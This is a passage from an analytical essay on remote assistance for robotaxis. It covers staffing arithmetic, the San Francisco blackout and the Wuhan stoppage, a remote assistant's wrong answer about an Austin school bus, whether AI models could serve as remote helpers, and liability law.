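Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer staffing figure. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that by September 2026 Waymo was running commercial services in 13 metropolitan areas and not disclosing exact fleet sizes. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars. To keep the February ratio for that many, it would need about 105 assistants on duty. If it still had 70 on duty, the ratio would be 64 cars per assistant, and HEADCOUNT would have failed over those nine months.

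Remote driving takes far more people than remote assistance. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated Dutch trucks that people drove remotely for entire trips. A company needed up to 0.6 remote drivers per truck (about 1.7 trucks per driver) to avoid any delay, or as few as 0.4 (2.5 trucks per driver) if it accepted small delays. One driver can cover more than one truck because they can drive another while the first is loading or unloading. The old Chinese requirement of one operator for every three robotaxis was close to these ratios.

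### Why large fleets need fewer assistants per car

If every car requests help once an hour and each request takes an assistant one minute, sixty cars will keep one assistant busy on average. Queueing theorists call this average number of busy people the load, and it equals the request rate multiplied by the handling time. But one assistant is not enough for a load of 1, because requests sometimes arrive close together.

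Call centres estimate how many people they need with a formula called Erlang C. Noah Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote help for cars. With load A and N assistants, the probability that a request has to wait is:

P = W / (W + Σ Aᵏ/k!), where W = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A), and the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1

The table shows the smallest staff that can answer at least 95% of requests immediately.

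| Cars on the road | Load | Assistants needed | Spare assistants | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 600 | 10 | 17 | 7 | 35 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 119 | 19 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 1,056 | 56 | 57 |

The spare staff needed grows roughly with the square root of the load, because independent requests partly even out. When the load grows tenfold, the spare staff grows only two or three times. Around a load of 100, the number of cars needing help typically varies by about 10, or 10%, while around a load of 10,000 it varies by about 100, or 1%.

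In this example, each assistant ends up covering almost four times as many cars even though the software never improves. A company that reports a rising ratio of cars to assistants may therefore just have a bigger fleet. But growth can't raise the ratio above 60 if each car makes one request an hour and each answer takes one minute, and a fleet of 6,000 cars already reaches 50. A company with 70 assistants on duty probably has most of the benefit of pooling already, so further large savings would have to come from fewer requests or quicker answers.

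Specialisation reduces the benefit of pooling. If a company splits a load of 100 into ten separate groups, each with its own certified staff, it needs 170 assistants instead of 119. Waymo loses some of this benefit because it certifies assistants for particular types of request and keeps its Event Response Team in the United States.

Small fleets have a different problem, because they too need someone on duty around the clock. At $30 an hour, staffing one position continuously costs about $263,000 a year. Waymo's cars average roughly 70,000 miles a year each. Spread over ten such cars, the position costs 38 cents a mile, but over 3,000 it costs about an eighth of a cent, which is almost nothing for a large company. A start-up with ten delivery robots would probably want to share a call centre with other companies.

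### An estimate for all American driving

Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough for the United States if software drove every vehicle. American vehicles operate for 101 billion hours a year, which puts about 12 million on the road at an average moment. He assumed that each would need five minutes of help once every 397 hours.

Those assumptions imply about 254 million requests and 21 million hours of work a year, so on average only about 2,400 operators would be busy at once. The rest of the 19,072 operators presumably cover other shifts, busy hours and spare capacity.

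The weak point in Goodall's estimate is the 397-hour figure, which is based on Waymo's disengagements rather than requests for help. Those disengagements happened about once every 11,000 miles in California in 2018. In 2026, stops with remote help in the state happened about once every 200 miles. At that rate, with the same five minutes per stop, the estimate would rise to roughly a million operators. Neither estimate is a forecast, since most American driving is easier than driving in San Francisco and the count of stops misses short requests. The two are too far apart to say much about national staffing without real request rates.

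Goodall mainly discusses emergencies in which a government stops the cars in a whole city, for instance by jamming their wireless signals or marking roads as closed on digital maps. His example is Boston, where the authorities asked residents to stay indoors during the 2013 hunt for the marathon bombers. About 147,000 vehicles are on Boston's roads at an average moment. If they all needed a remote driver at the same time, the 19,072 operators for the entire country would be too few.

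Even with every operator at work, each would have about eight cars to handle, which would take around 40 minutes at five minutes a car. With a quarter of the operators on shift, it would take over two and a half hours. If the cars needed somebody to drive them all the way home, it would take much longer.

### Requests that arrive in batches

Erlang C assumes that cars request help independently of one another. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies what happens when requests arrive in batches. It considers an unusual kind of help, in which a car that expects trouble simulates many possible futures and sends them all to a pool of people, who each say what the car should do in one of them. One uncertain car might therefore create hundreds of small tasks.

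They found that the required staff grows in direct proportion to the size of the batches but more slowly than their number. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis, but in their calculations it needed only about 1.8 times as many operators.

A simpler version of their model shows why. Suppose an average of 100 tasks are in progress and requests arrive one at a time. The standard deviation is then about 10, so a company that wants two standard deviations of spare capacity needs 20 extra people. If the same requests arrive in batches of 25, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to about 36 and the company needs 72 extra people.

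Daw and colleagues mention disasters as another source of batches, and the same arithmetic applies to a surge in demand. If twice as many cars stall together, a company needs twice as many people to help them in the same time. The staffing rule applies less well, because their batches arrive routinely, so it makes sense to employ people for them, whereas a city-wide blackout may happen once in several years.

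### The San Francisco blackout

The substation fire of 20 December 2025 left many of San Francisco's traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the fire. It also says the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

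According to a timeline Waymo gave the state utilities commission in January, some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. At 5:55, the company suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

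City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show that problems began earlier. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in. At 5:14 an ambulance set out for an address near Seventh Street, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

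Dispatchers, like the remote assistants, had too much to do. They called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

SFMTA counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymos blocked public transport, and one of these incidents delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its staff missed many others because they were busy. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly.

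Waymo logged 1,593 long stops during the blackout, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks, and of two cases where first responders moved a car. But the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

A small excess of requests can cause such a backlog. If 70 assistants could together answer 70 requests a minute and 75 arrived, 275 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, the time between the start of the surge and the suspension in Waymo's account. A new request would then take almost four minutes to reach a person. A car in Phoenix would join the same queue unless the company gave it priority. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the number of assistants working that evening.

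### Whether the answer is more staff

Koopman blamed the jam on Waymo's lack of capacity to help so many cars, and told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. He worried more about an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he and Cummings said companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

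In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the problem lay in how requests for help were queued. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and says they can cause delays that keep growing beyond what a shortage of people would explain. Some of the stuck Waymos were blocking other Waymos, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately could send an assistant to help a car that another car is still blocking.

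He also considered the possibility that the cars couldn't reach their assistants. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reported that the cellular network was down during the blackout, and extra staff can't help a car without a connection. But Waymo describes a backlog of requests, which means many got through, and nearly all the stopped cars later drove on. Lost connections may have made things worse, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

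Waymo responded mostly by reducing the demand for help. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in these requests also triggers an alert, which should let managers react sooner.

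This is a good answer to the problem of dark traffic lights. The cars crossed thousands of them, and a check that made sense for a few hundred cars became a hazard when many more requested it at once. If the software was usually right, removing most of the checks is cheaper and faster than hiring people to approve them. But nobody will catch the mistakes those checks used to catch. Waymo has not published how often assistants told a car at a dark junction not to go.

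The answer is less convincing for other emergencies. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, gas leaks, damaged bridges and people standing in the road, and a blackout marker on the map wouldn't resolve those requests. Waymo had also responded slowly in an emergency before the December jam. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

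At a hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the company analyses demand and can increase the supply of assistants to match. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. SFCTA records that Waymo also declined to say when it would have more capacity, or to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published how many of each it had worldwide. Without knowing how many assistants Waymo can add in an emergency, the city can't tell whether the company could handle a blackout twice as large.

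### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and later reported no injuries and a suspected system failure, according to *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026).

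Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a passenger who needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the cars had likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems, so remote staff may not have faced a surge of requests. Apollo Go relies on remote driving when its cars need help. A lost connection would have stopped the cars and kept remote drivers from helping them, even if there had been a driver for every car. Baidu needed people who could answer the phone and people who could get to the cars.

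A company that operates in many cities can absorb a local blackout more easily because most of its cars are somewhere else. In December, about a third of Waymo's fleet was in the affected part of San Francisco at some point. That share should be smaller for a power cut in any one city now that Waymo operates in 13 metropolitan areas. Wuhan also shows a limit to this pooling, because a faulty software update or a failed central server could stop cars in all of those areas at once.

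### Peak demand and the lasting cost

Ordinary busy periods are easy to plan for, since a company can schedule more people for Friday evening. Daw and colleagues assumed from New York taxi data that the busiest hour has about 6% of the day's driving, compared with 4% if driving were spread evenly. Emergencies are much harder to plan for, and better software widens the gap between an ordinary day and an emergency.

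A future fleet of 30,000 cars might request help one-twentieth as often per mile as Waymo's cars do now. If Waymo's present fleet of 3,000 produces a load of 50, the larger fleet would produce a load of 25. By the Erlang formula, 35 assistants could handle that load, at about half a cent a mile. But if the power failed in a city where 8,000 of the cars were driving, and each car sent one request that took a minute to answer, the 35 assistants would need nearly four hours to answer them all. Answering them all within ten minutes would take 800 assistants, and keeping that many on duty all year would cost about 10 cents a mile, slightly more than the estimate for Waymo today.

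In that future, the peak would account for nearly all of the cost if the company staffed for it, but the company has cheaper options. Paying 765 of the 800 people $3 an hour to be on call at home would add about one cent a mile, though they would need several minutes to log in while an ambulance may be waiting. The company could also change the software so that the cars don't request help in that situation, as Waymo has tried to do, or program the cars to clear the junction before they wait.

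The cheapest choice may be to accept the occasional shutdown. Keeping fifty extra assistants on duty around the clock would cost about $13 million a year at $30 an hour. Waymo told the commission that it provides tens of thousands of rides a day in California. A full day's statewide suspension would cost it $600,000 in fares if it lost 30,000 rides at $20 each. On those assumptions, the extra assistants would pay for themselves only if they prevented at least 22 days of suspension a year.

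That calculation leaves out everyone outside the company. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, said her city's first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Smith describes first responders' work in San Francisco and Austin as a subsidy to the industry. So COST, as a share of a company's spending per mile, could fall close to zero while DEPENDENCE remained, because firefighters and bus passengers would bear the consequences of a staff shortage.

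Governments can make it more expensive for a company to have too few staff in an emergency. A few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, Beijing suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg reporting that Gioino cites. The suspension stopped companies from adding cars or moving into new cities, even if their own cars had not failed. A company that expects such a penalty has a much stronger reason to pay for people it will hardly ever need. Otherwise, companies will probably keep staffing for average demand and again have too few people on duty in the next large surge.

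## Whether the helper has to be human

Extra assistants are worth paying for only if they give good answers, and they may not have to be people. A company could send some requests to an AI model in a data centre, which would also be remote help. If the model could handle every request, PRESENCE would be false even if cars never stopped encountering new situations.

Koopman names four conditions that remote help must meet to be safe:

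1. The car knows when to ask.
2. The assistant understands the scene.
3. The assistant has enough time and authority to fix the problem.
4. The assistant's mistakes are rare, because the car often can't correct them.

He adds that every robotaxi incident in the news is, in a sense, a failure of one of these. Replacing the human assistants with an AI model would mainly affect the second and fourth, since the car has to request help before a person or a model can provide it.

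### A wrong answer in Austin

The school bus that a Waymo assistant misjudged on 12 January 2026 had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The morning was clear and the road dry. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

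Three drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed, but nobody crashed.

The car had done the right thing until a person gave it the wrong answer. But five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, even though they could see it directly. The NTSB's account doesn't explain the assistant's mistake. The picture may have been poor, the assistant may have answered too quickly, or the assistant may have seen four cars go past and assumed that the signals were off.

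The NTSB later looked into another Waymo that passed an Austin school bus, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators began examining in November whether Waymo's recall had fixed the fault. The fault can make a car pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". The 12 January incident fits that description, but this doesn't show how often an assistant was involved. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

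Koopman describes a case that predates the one in Austin. In January 2024, a Waymo ran a red light because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

### Why the software accepted the answer

Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". McNamara wrote that Waymo checks every software release to make sure its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions.

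Such assurances are believable for paths, which a car can check against its own sensors, but much less so for facts. The car in Austin asked about the bus because it couldn't settle the question itself, so it had little to check the answer against. Koopman similarly argues that a car that asks whether a light is red can't be expected to detect a wrong answer in time.

A company could still limit the damage by requiring more evidence for the car to proceed than for it to stay stopped. If the software estimated at least a 20% chance that a bus was loading children, a single "No" would not be enough, and the car could wait for a second opinion or for the bus to leave. It would sometimes wait needlessly behind parked buses.

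Motional told Markey that its remote help had never contributed to a crash or near miss. But its cars typically have a person on board who could step in after bad advice.

### What people can see from a distance

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) uses a standard model that divides it into three levels. For example, a remote assistant has to notice a pedestrian, understand that the pedestrian is crossing the car's lane, and predict where they will be in a few seconds. A mistake at one level leads to mistakes at the next. The paper also cites earlier work in which remote observers did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects on video.

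For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues showed ten people eight videos from motorways, rural roads, residential streets and main roads. When each video stopped, the viewers described aloud what was happening and what might happen next. The researchers used open descriptions because fixed questions can tell people what to look for. This was a good way to find out what viewers notice, but ten people are too few to estimate how often a trained assistant would miss something important.

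More information doesn't always help people understand a driving scene. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, tested whether adding a rear view or sound helped people understand 16 driving videos, and found that they understood the scenes less well with the rear view. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate decisions when they watched 360-degree video in a headset than on a screen. So a company might get better answers from the same helpers by changing how it shows them a scene.

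An assistant may also need to see what happened before the request. Koopman asks, for example, whether a pedestrian on the ground was hit or just tripped, and whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. He thinks understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer, while Waymo says its average exchange takes a matter of seconds. Both could be right, since if 95% of requests take three seconds and 5% take 40, the average is just under five.

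The danger is that a company looks only at the average. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car is blocking a street. But an assistant who feels pressure to be quick will cut the most time from the hard requests, which are the ones that need it.

### How much delay matters

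The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the companies' figures for how long a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and an assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, if given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | |
| Nuro | 200 | |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | |
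| Zoox | | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It says no research or federal standard gives a similar limit for remote assistance.

A limit in milliseconds would probably matter little for assistance. Someone walking at 3 mph covers about a foot in 250 milliseconds, but 22 feet in the five seconds an assistant might spend looking and answering. Even with a perfect connection, the picture the assistant looked at can be out of date by the time the car gets the answer, so the car has to check for people again before it moves.

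The report also criticises Waymo for the delay in signals to the Philippines, but delay is a poor argument against overseas assistants. Waymo's signals do take two-thirds longer to reach the Philippines than to reach its American centres, but the difference is a tenth of a second each way, and Motional's signals take longer to reach Las Vegas than Waymo's take to reach the Philippines.

Delay is a better argument against remote driving. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote drivers, a car travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds. But delay is not the only problem. Electrek describes a Tesla operator who took over a stuck car in July 2025, turned left, and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Another drove into a construction barricade in January 2026. Neither obstacle was moving, so the operators may have misjudged what was around the car.

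Koopman's third condition also includes authority. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting, its remote staff could not drive it away. According to Axios, a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to switch off the self-driving system with Waymo's help and move the car. A smarter assistant would not have helped much, because the limit was what Waymo allows assistants to do.

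Giving remote assistants more control also gives them more work. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described how a remote driver assesses the situation, takes over, drives, returns the vehicle to a safe state, and hands control back. Each step takes time and gives the driver another chance to make a mistake.

### Overseas staff and driving licences

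Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, because traffic rules differ between countries and a licence shows that someone has met a minimum standard.

McNamara replies that the overseas assistants learn local American road rules, have clean driving records, and pass an English test. Waymo retrains all its assistants every six months. It also tests their colour vision and spatial recognition, which seem more relevant to the job than parking skills.

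The Austin case doesn't support either side, because the assistant was in Michigan and the question, whether a bus's signals were active, required no special knowledge of Texas law. Waymo could help settle the dispute by publishing error rates for its American and Philippine centres on the same kinds of request. Without those rates, the licence is a proxy for accuracy, which a company could measure directly.

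A driving licence can be a poor measure of a remote assistant's ability. A few of Motional's assistants have no licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Someone who can't operate a car's pedals may still be excellent at reading a street scene. A separate argument for keeping assistants subject to American law concerns who is held responsible for a mistake.

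If the real requirement is skill at reading scenes, a company can test an AI model for it too.

### When the car doesn't ask

A helper, human or not, can't answer a request that the car never sends. Assistants mostly don't monitor the cars, and Tesla's can't connect to a car unless the software assigns them to it. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, as Koopman points out, so a car may not request help when it needs it.

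The mathematics of a simple classifier shows how this happens. Suppose software has learned to sort roads into "wet" and "dry". It gives each category a score, s, and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

P(wet) = e^(s_wet) / (e^(s_wet) + e^(s_dry))

With scores of 8 for wet and 2 for dry, the software assigns a 99.75% probability to the road being wet. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so if the road is covered in ice, the software still divides that 100% between wet and dry. In many networks, the scores grow as an input moves further from the training data, which can push the probability of one answer even higher. If both scores double, the probability of "wet" rises to 99.9994%.

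Engineers can add a separate check that measures how far a scene is from anything in the training data, or one that runs several models and looks for disagreement. A frozen road should be fairly easy to flag this way if the training data contain only wet and dry ones. Koopman's road worker with a stop sign is harder to flag, because the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar.

A robot must also respond correctly to the strange situations it detects. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A separate recall covered cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA says Waymo will update the software to detect when a car is in such a zone,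 so that fault seems to begin with a failure to recognise the situation.

Even with a good check, a company must choose between more needless requests and more missed ones. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 scenes confuse the software. The table compares two settings of one imaginary check.

| | Asks readily | Asks rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing scenes that lead to a request | 95 | 70 |
| Confusing scenes missed | 5 | 30 |
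| Needless requests | about 5,000 | about 100 |
| Total requests | about 5,100 | about 170 |

Switching from the first setting to the second would cut the company's requests by 97%, but its cars would miss six times as many confusing scenes. If people answer every request, the company has a strong financial reason to switch. The best safety argument for using AI as a helper is that if an answer cost almost nothing, the company could let cars request help whenever they were slightly uncertain.

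### Three jobs for an AI helper

None of the companies' letters to Markey describes an AI model answering requests. Koopman thinks some company will inevitably try using one because of the pressure to cut costs. He worries that companies will be careless, since they already claim that remote help has no safety role. If nobody treats the answers as important for safety, a model that makes things up may look acceptable.

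An AI model could answer robots' requests itself, draft answers for a person to approve, or decide which requests a person needs to see.

Answering the robot's questions is the most ambitious role for a model. In an example from the newsletter Changing Lanes, someone has knocked over some of the cones in a construction zone, and the car can't tell which lane is closed. A remote operator looks at the pictures and replies that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. A model might handle this request. A model in a data centre can be much larger than one in a car, and it can spend several seconds on a single question. Its task is also easier than that of the driving models that did badly on unusual scenes in early 2026, because those had to plan a whole path.

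A model would be most useful in a demand surge. In the earlier example of a blackout that affected 8,000 cars, 35 assistants needed nearly four hours to answer one request from each car. With enough rented computing power, a model could answer them all within minutes. It would not help cars that had lost their connection, as those in Wuhan probably had. Unlike 35 tired assistants, whose mistakes would vary, the model could also make the same mistake 8,000 times before anyone noticed.

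Drafting keeps a person involved, and some companies already do something similar. Assistants at May Mobility and Motional can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes. But people stop checking when the proposals are nearly always right. Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong. An assistant who catches 90% of the bad drafts lets through two errors per 1,000 requests. One who has approved good drafts all day and catches only half lets through ten, as many as an assistant who works alone and is wrong 1% of the time.

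Koopman imagines a tired, poorly paid assistant working against a timer, whose AI helper says "don't worry, it's fine". To keep assistants from simply accepting the AI's answer, a company could have them answer some requests before they see its draft. It could also use recorded scenes to insert drafts it knows are wrong, and count how many the assistants catch.

Filtering saves labour without the model giving advice. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested a display for people supervising automated vehicles. It estimated the probability that a vehicle needed help, started a timer when the vehicle stopped, and gave an alert after ten seconds. Unnecessary interventions fell. Holding requests for help for a few seconds might work in the same way, since the car could resolve many of them by itself before they reached the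 queue.

But nobody sees the requests that a filter drops, so its mistakes go unnoticed. A company should still send a random sample of the dropped requests to people. If a filter dropped 100,000 requests a month, reviewing 1% would mean 1,000 checks, or about eight hours of work at 30 seconds each.

### Shared blind spots

The strongest objection to an AI helper is that it might fail in the same places as the car. Suppose the car's software would wrongly drive on in 1% of difficult scenes, and a second model that must approve the move is also wrong in 1% of them. How often both are wrong depends on whether their errors are related:

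- If the errors are independent: 1% × 1% = 1 in 10,000 scenes.
- If the helper is wrong in 30% of the scenes that the car gets wrong: 1% × 30% = 30 in 10,000 scenes.

A person who is wrong in 5% of scenes, independently of the car, would leave five errors in 10,000 scenes. That person makes five times as many mistakes as the model but would leave one-sixth as many of the car's errors uncorrected. A company that compared only their overall error rates would wrongly choose the model.

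Two models are likely to share mistakes if they learned from the same driving records, or if one helped to train the other. Waymo has used Gemini to train part of its driving model, so Gemini would be a questionable choice as an independent adviser to its cars. A model from another developer would probably be better, though it would have learned from much of the same internet data.

People's errors aren't fully independent of the car's either. A human assistant sees the street through the car's cameras, so glare or a dirty lens can mislead both the person and the car's software. People can also copy one another, as some of the drivers on East Oltorf Street may have done.

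People also get tired. Interiano says Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla uses software to detect inattentive staff. The breaks and monitoring are sensible, but an AI model wouldn't need them because it doesn't get tired. A model could also review the full minute of video before a request in far less than a minute, which would help with Koopman's missed "road closed" sign.

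Only companies have the data needed for this comparison. Waymo logs every interaction and reviews a sample for quality. It could run a model on past requests, compare its answers with the human assistants', and have experts settle the disagreements. It would also need to check a sample of the cases where they agreed, to catch mistakes they share. The most useful result would be the model's error rate in scenes that the driving software got wrong.

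Testing a model on common requests would be quick. If it answered 3,000 in a row correctly, Waymo could be 95% confident that the model's error rate was below about one in 1,000. At last summer's rate of stops with remote help in California, Waymo would have enough examples of ordinary obstructions within days. Rare requests would take much longer. If one stop in 500 involved a school bus, collecting 3,000 such stops at that rate would take more than two years. Recorded and simulated buses could speed this up, but the model would still need testing on real ones.

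It would therefore make sense for a company to hand requests over to a model one type at a time. Dirty seats and empty cabins could go first, since a wrong answer there does little harm. For a dark traffic light or a school bus, the company could let the car go only if a person and a model both agreed, which would reduce mistakes but not the number of staff. In Austin, a model that spotted the two stop arms could have kept the car where it was.

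Dealing with the aftermath of a crash would probably be the last task to be automated. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries. Software can place an emergency call and find a space at the kerb, but someone first has to be sure that nobody is under the car. These cases are too rare to provide thousands of test examples, and Cruise's crash in San Francisco showed what can happen when the software gets it wrong. Even a company that automated nearly all its remote help would have good reason to keep a few people on call for crashes.

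## Liability and public accountability as reasons to keep a person

Even if an AI model could answer every request as well as a person, some people would still want a human involved. An injured cyclist may need somebody to sue, and a firefighter needs somebody who can move a robotaxi parked across a hose. These needs don't depend on how often robots meet novel situations, so they could support PRESENCE even if engineers built robots that handled rare situations well.

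### A person to sue

A driver who carelessly injures someone usually has to pay for the harm under the law of negligence. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines negligence as taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Breaking a traffic law without an excuse generally counts as negligence automatically, so a victim who can show that the driver ran a red light has already proved much of the case. If the driver was on the job, the employer normally has to pay too, as the lawyer Susanna Gallun of the University of Texas told Yoshida in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*.

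A robotaxi has no driver to accuse, but people might accuse its remote assistant instead. The assistant is a person who made a decision that a jury could compare with what a reasonable person would have done.

This would help only some victims, because an assistant decides nothing when a car runs a red light without requesting help. To provide a human defendant for every crash, a company would need someone watching every car all the time, and it would lose most of the savings from removing the driver. A company that fears negligence claims might also get rid of its assistants so that no employee could give a careless answer. The liability argument could therefore work against PRESENCE.

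### Giving the manufacturer a driver's duty

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver" so that negligence law can still apply without keeping a person. If the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, a victim could sue the manufacturer for negligence. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, says the software would have to drive as well as a reasonable driver, not just an average one.

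In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its only occupant, a licensed driver, sleeps in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for naps. The police arrest the occupant. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible instead. It could not defend itself by showing that its cars had halved the death rate, because courts judge a driver on the facts of the particular crash.

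Manufacturers would also have the same legal defences as a human driver. Suppose a robotaxi injures a pedestrian who was looking at a phone, the loss is $100,000, and a jury finds the pedestrian 30% at fault. Under comparative fault rules, the manufacturer would pay $70,000. Under the older contributory negligence rule, it would pay nothing.

These defences could also let a company shift too much blame onto people who share control with its software. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman therefore want clear limits on when a company can claim that a human contributed to a crash. They have drafted statutory language for legislatures, but according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, none had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard by May 2026.

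Gallun told Yoshida that courts have no stable reference point for what "reasonable automated driving" means. A human driver can serve as one, at least when the car does something that people also do. The comparison works well for red lights, and fairly well for a car that stops in a junction for 20 minutes. It works less well when the car can see in every direction at once, because a manoeuvre that would be reckless for a human might be safe for the car.

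### Suing over a defective product

An injured person can already sue a manufacturer over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, but they have to show what was wrong with it. For driving software, that may mean paying experts to work out why the car acted as it did. Koopman told Yoshida that this route is too expensive for individual victims and unlikely to end well for them.

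His criticism is strongest for small claims. If a cyclist has $20,000 in medical bills and an expert review of the software costs $200,000, few lawyers would take the case to trial. If the crash caused a death or a lifelong disability, the same review might be worth paying for. A negligence claim would be cheaper in both cases if a video showed the car running a red light.

Koopman also writes that companies are currently immune to negligence suits over their technology. That seems too strong, since Gallun lists negligent deployment among the claims that lawyers now bring over automated vehicles. According to Greenberg Traurig, some courts have gone further and imposed strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness.

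All of these routes can make a company liable, and none requires a remote assistant. The liability argument for keeping a person is therefore mostly an argument for deciding clearly which company pays.

### What the word "advice" changes

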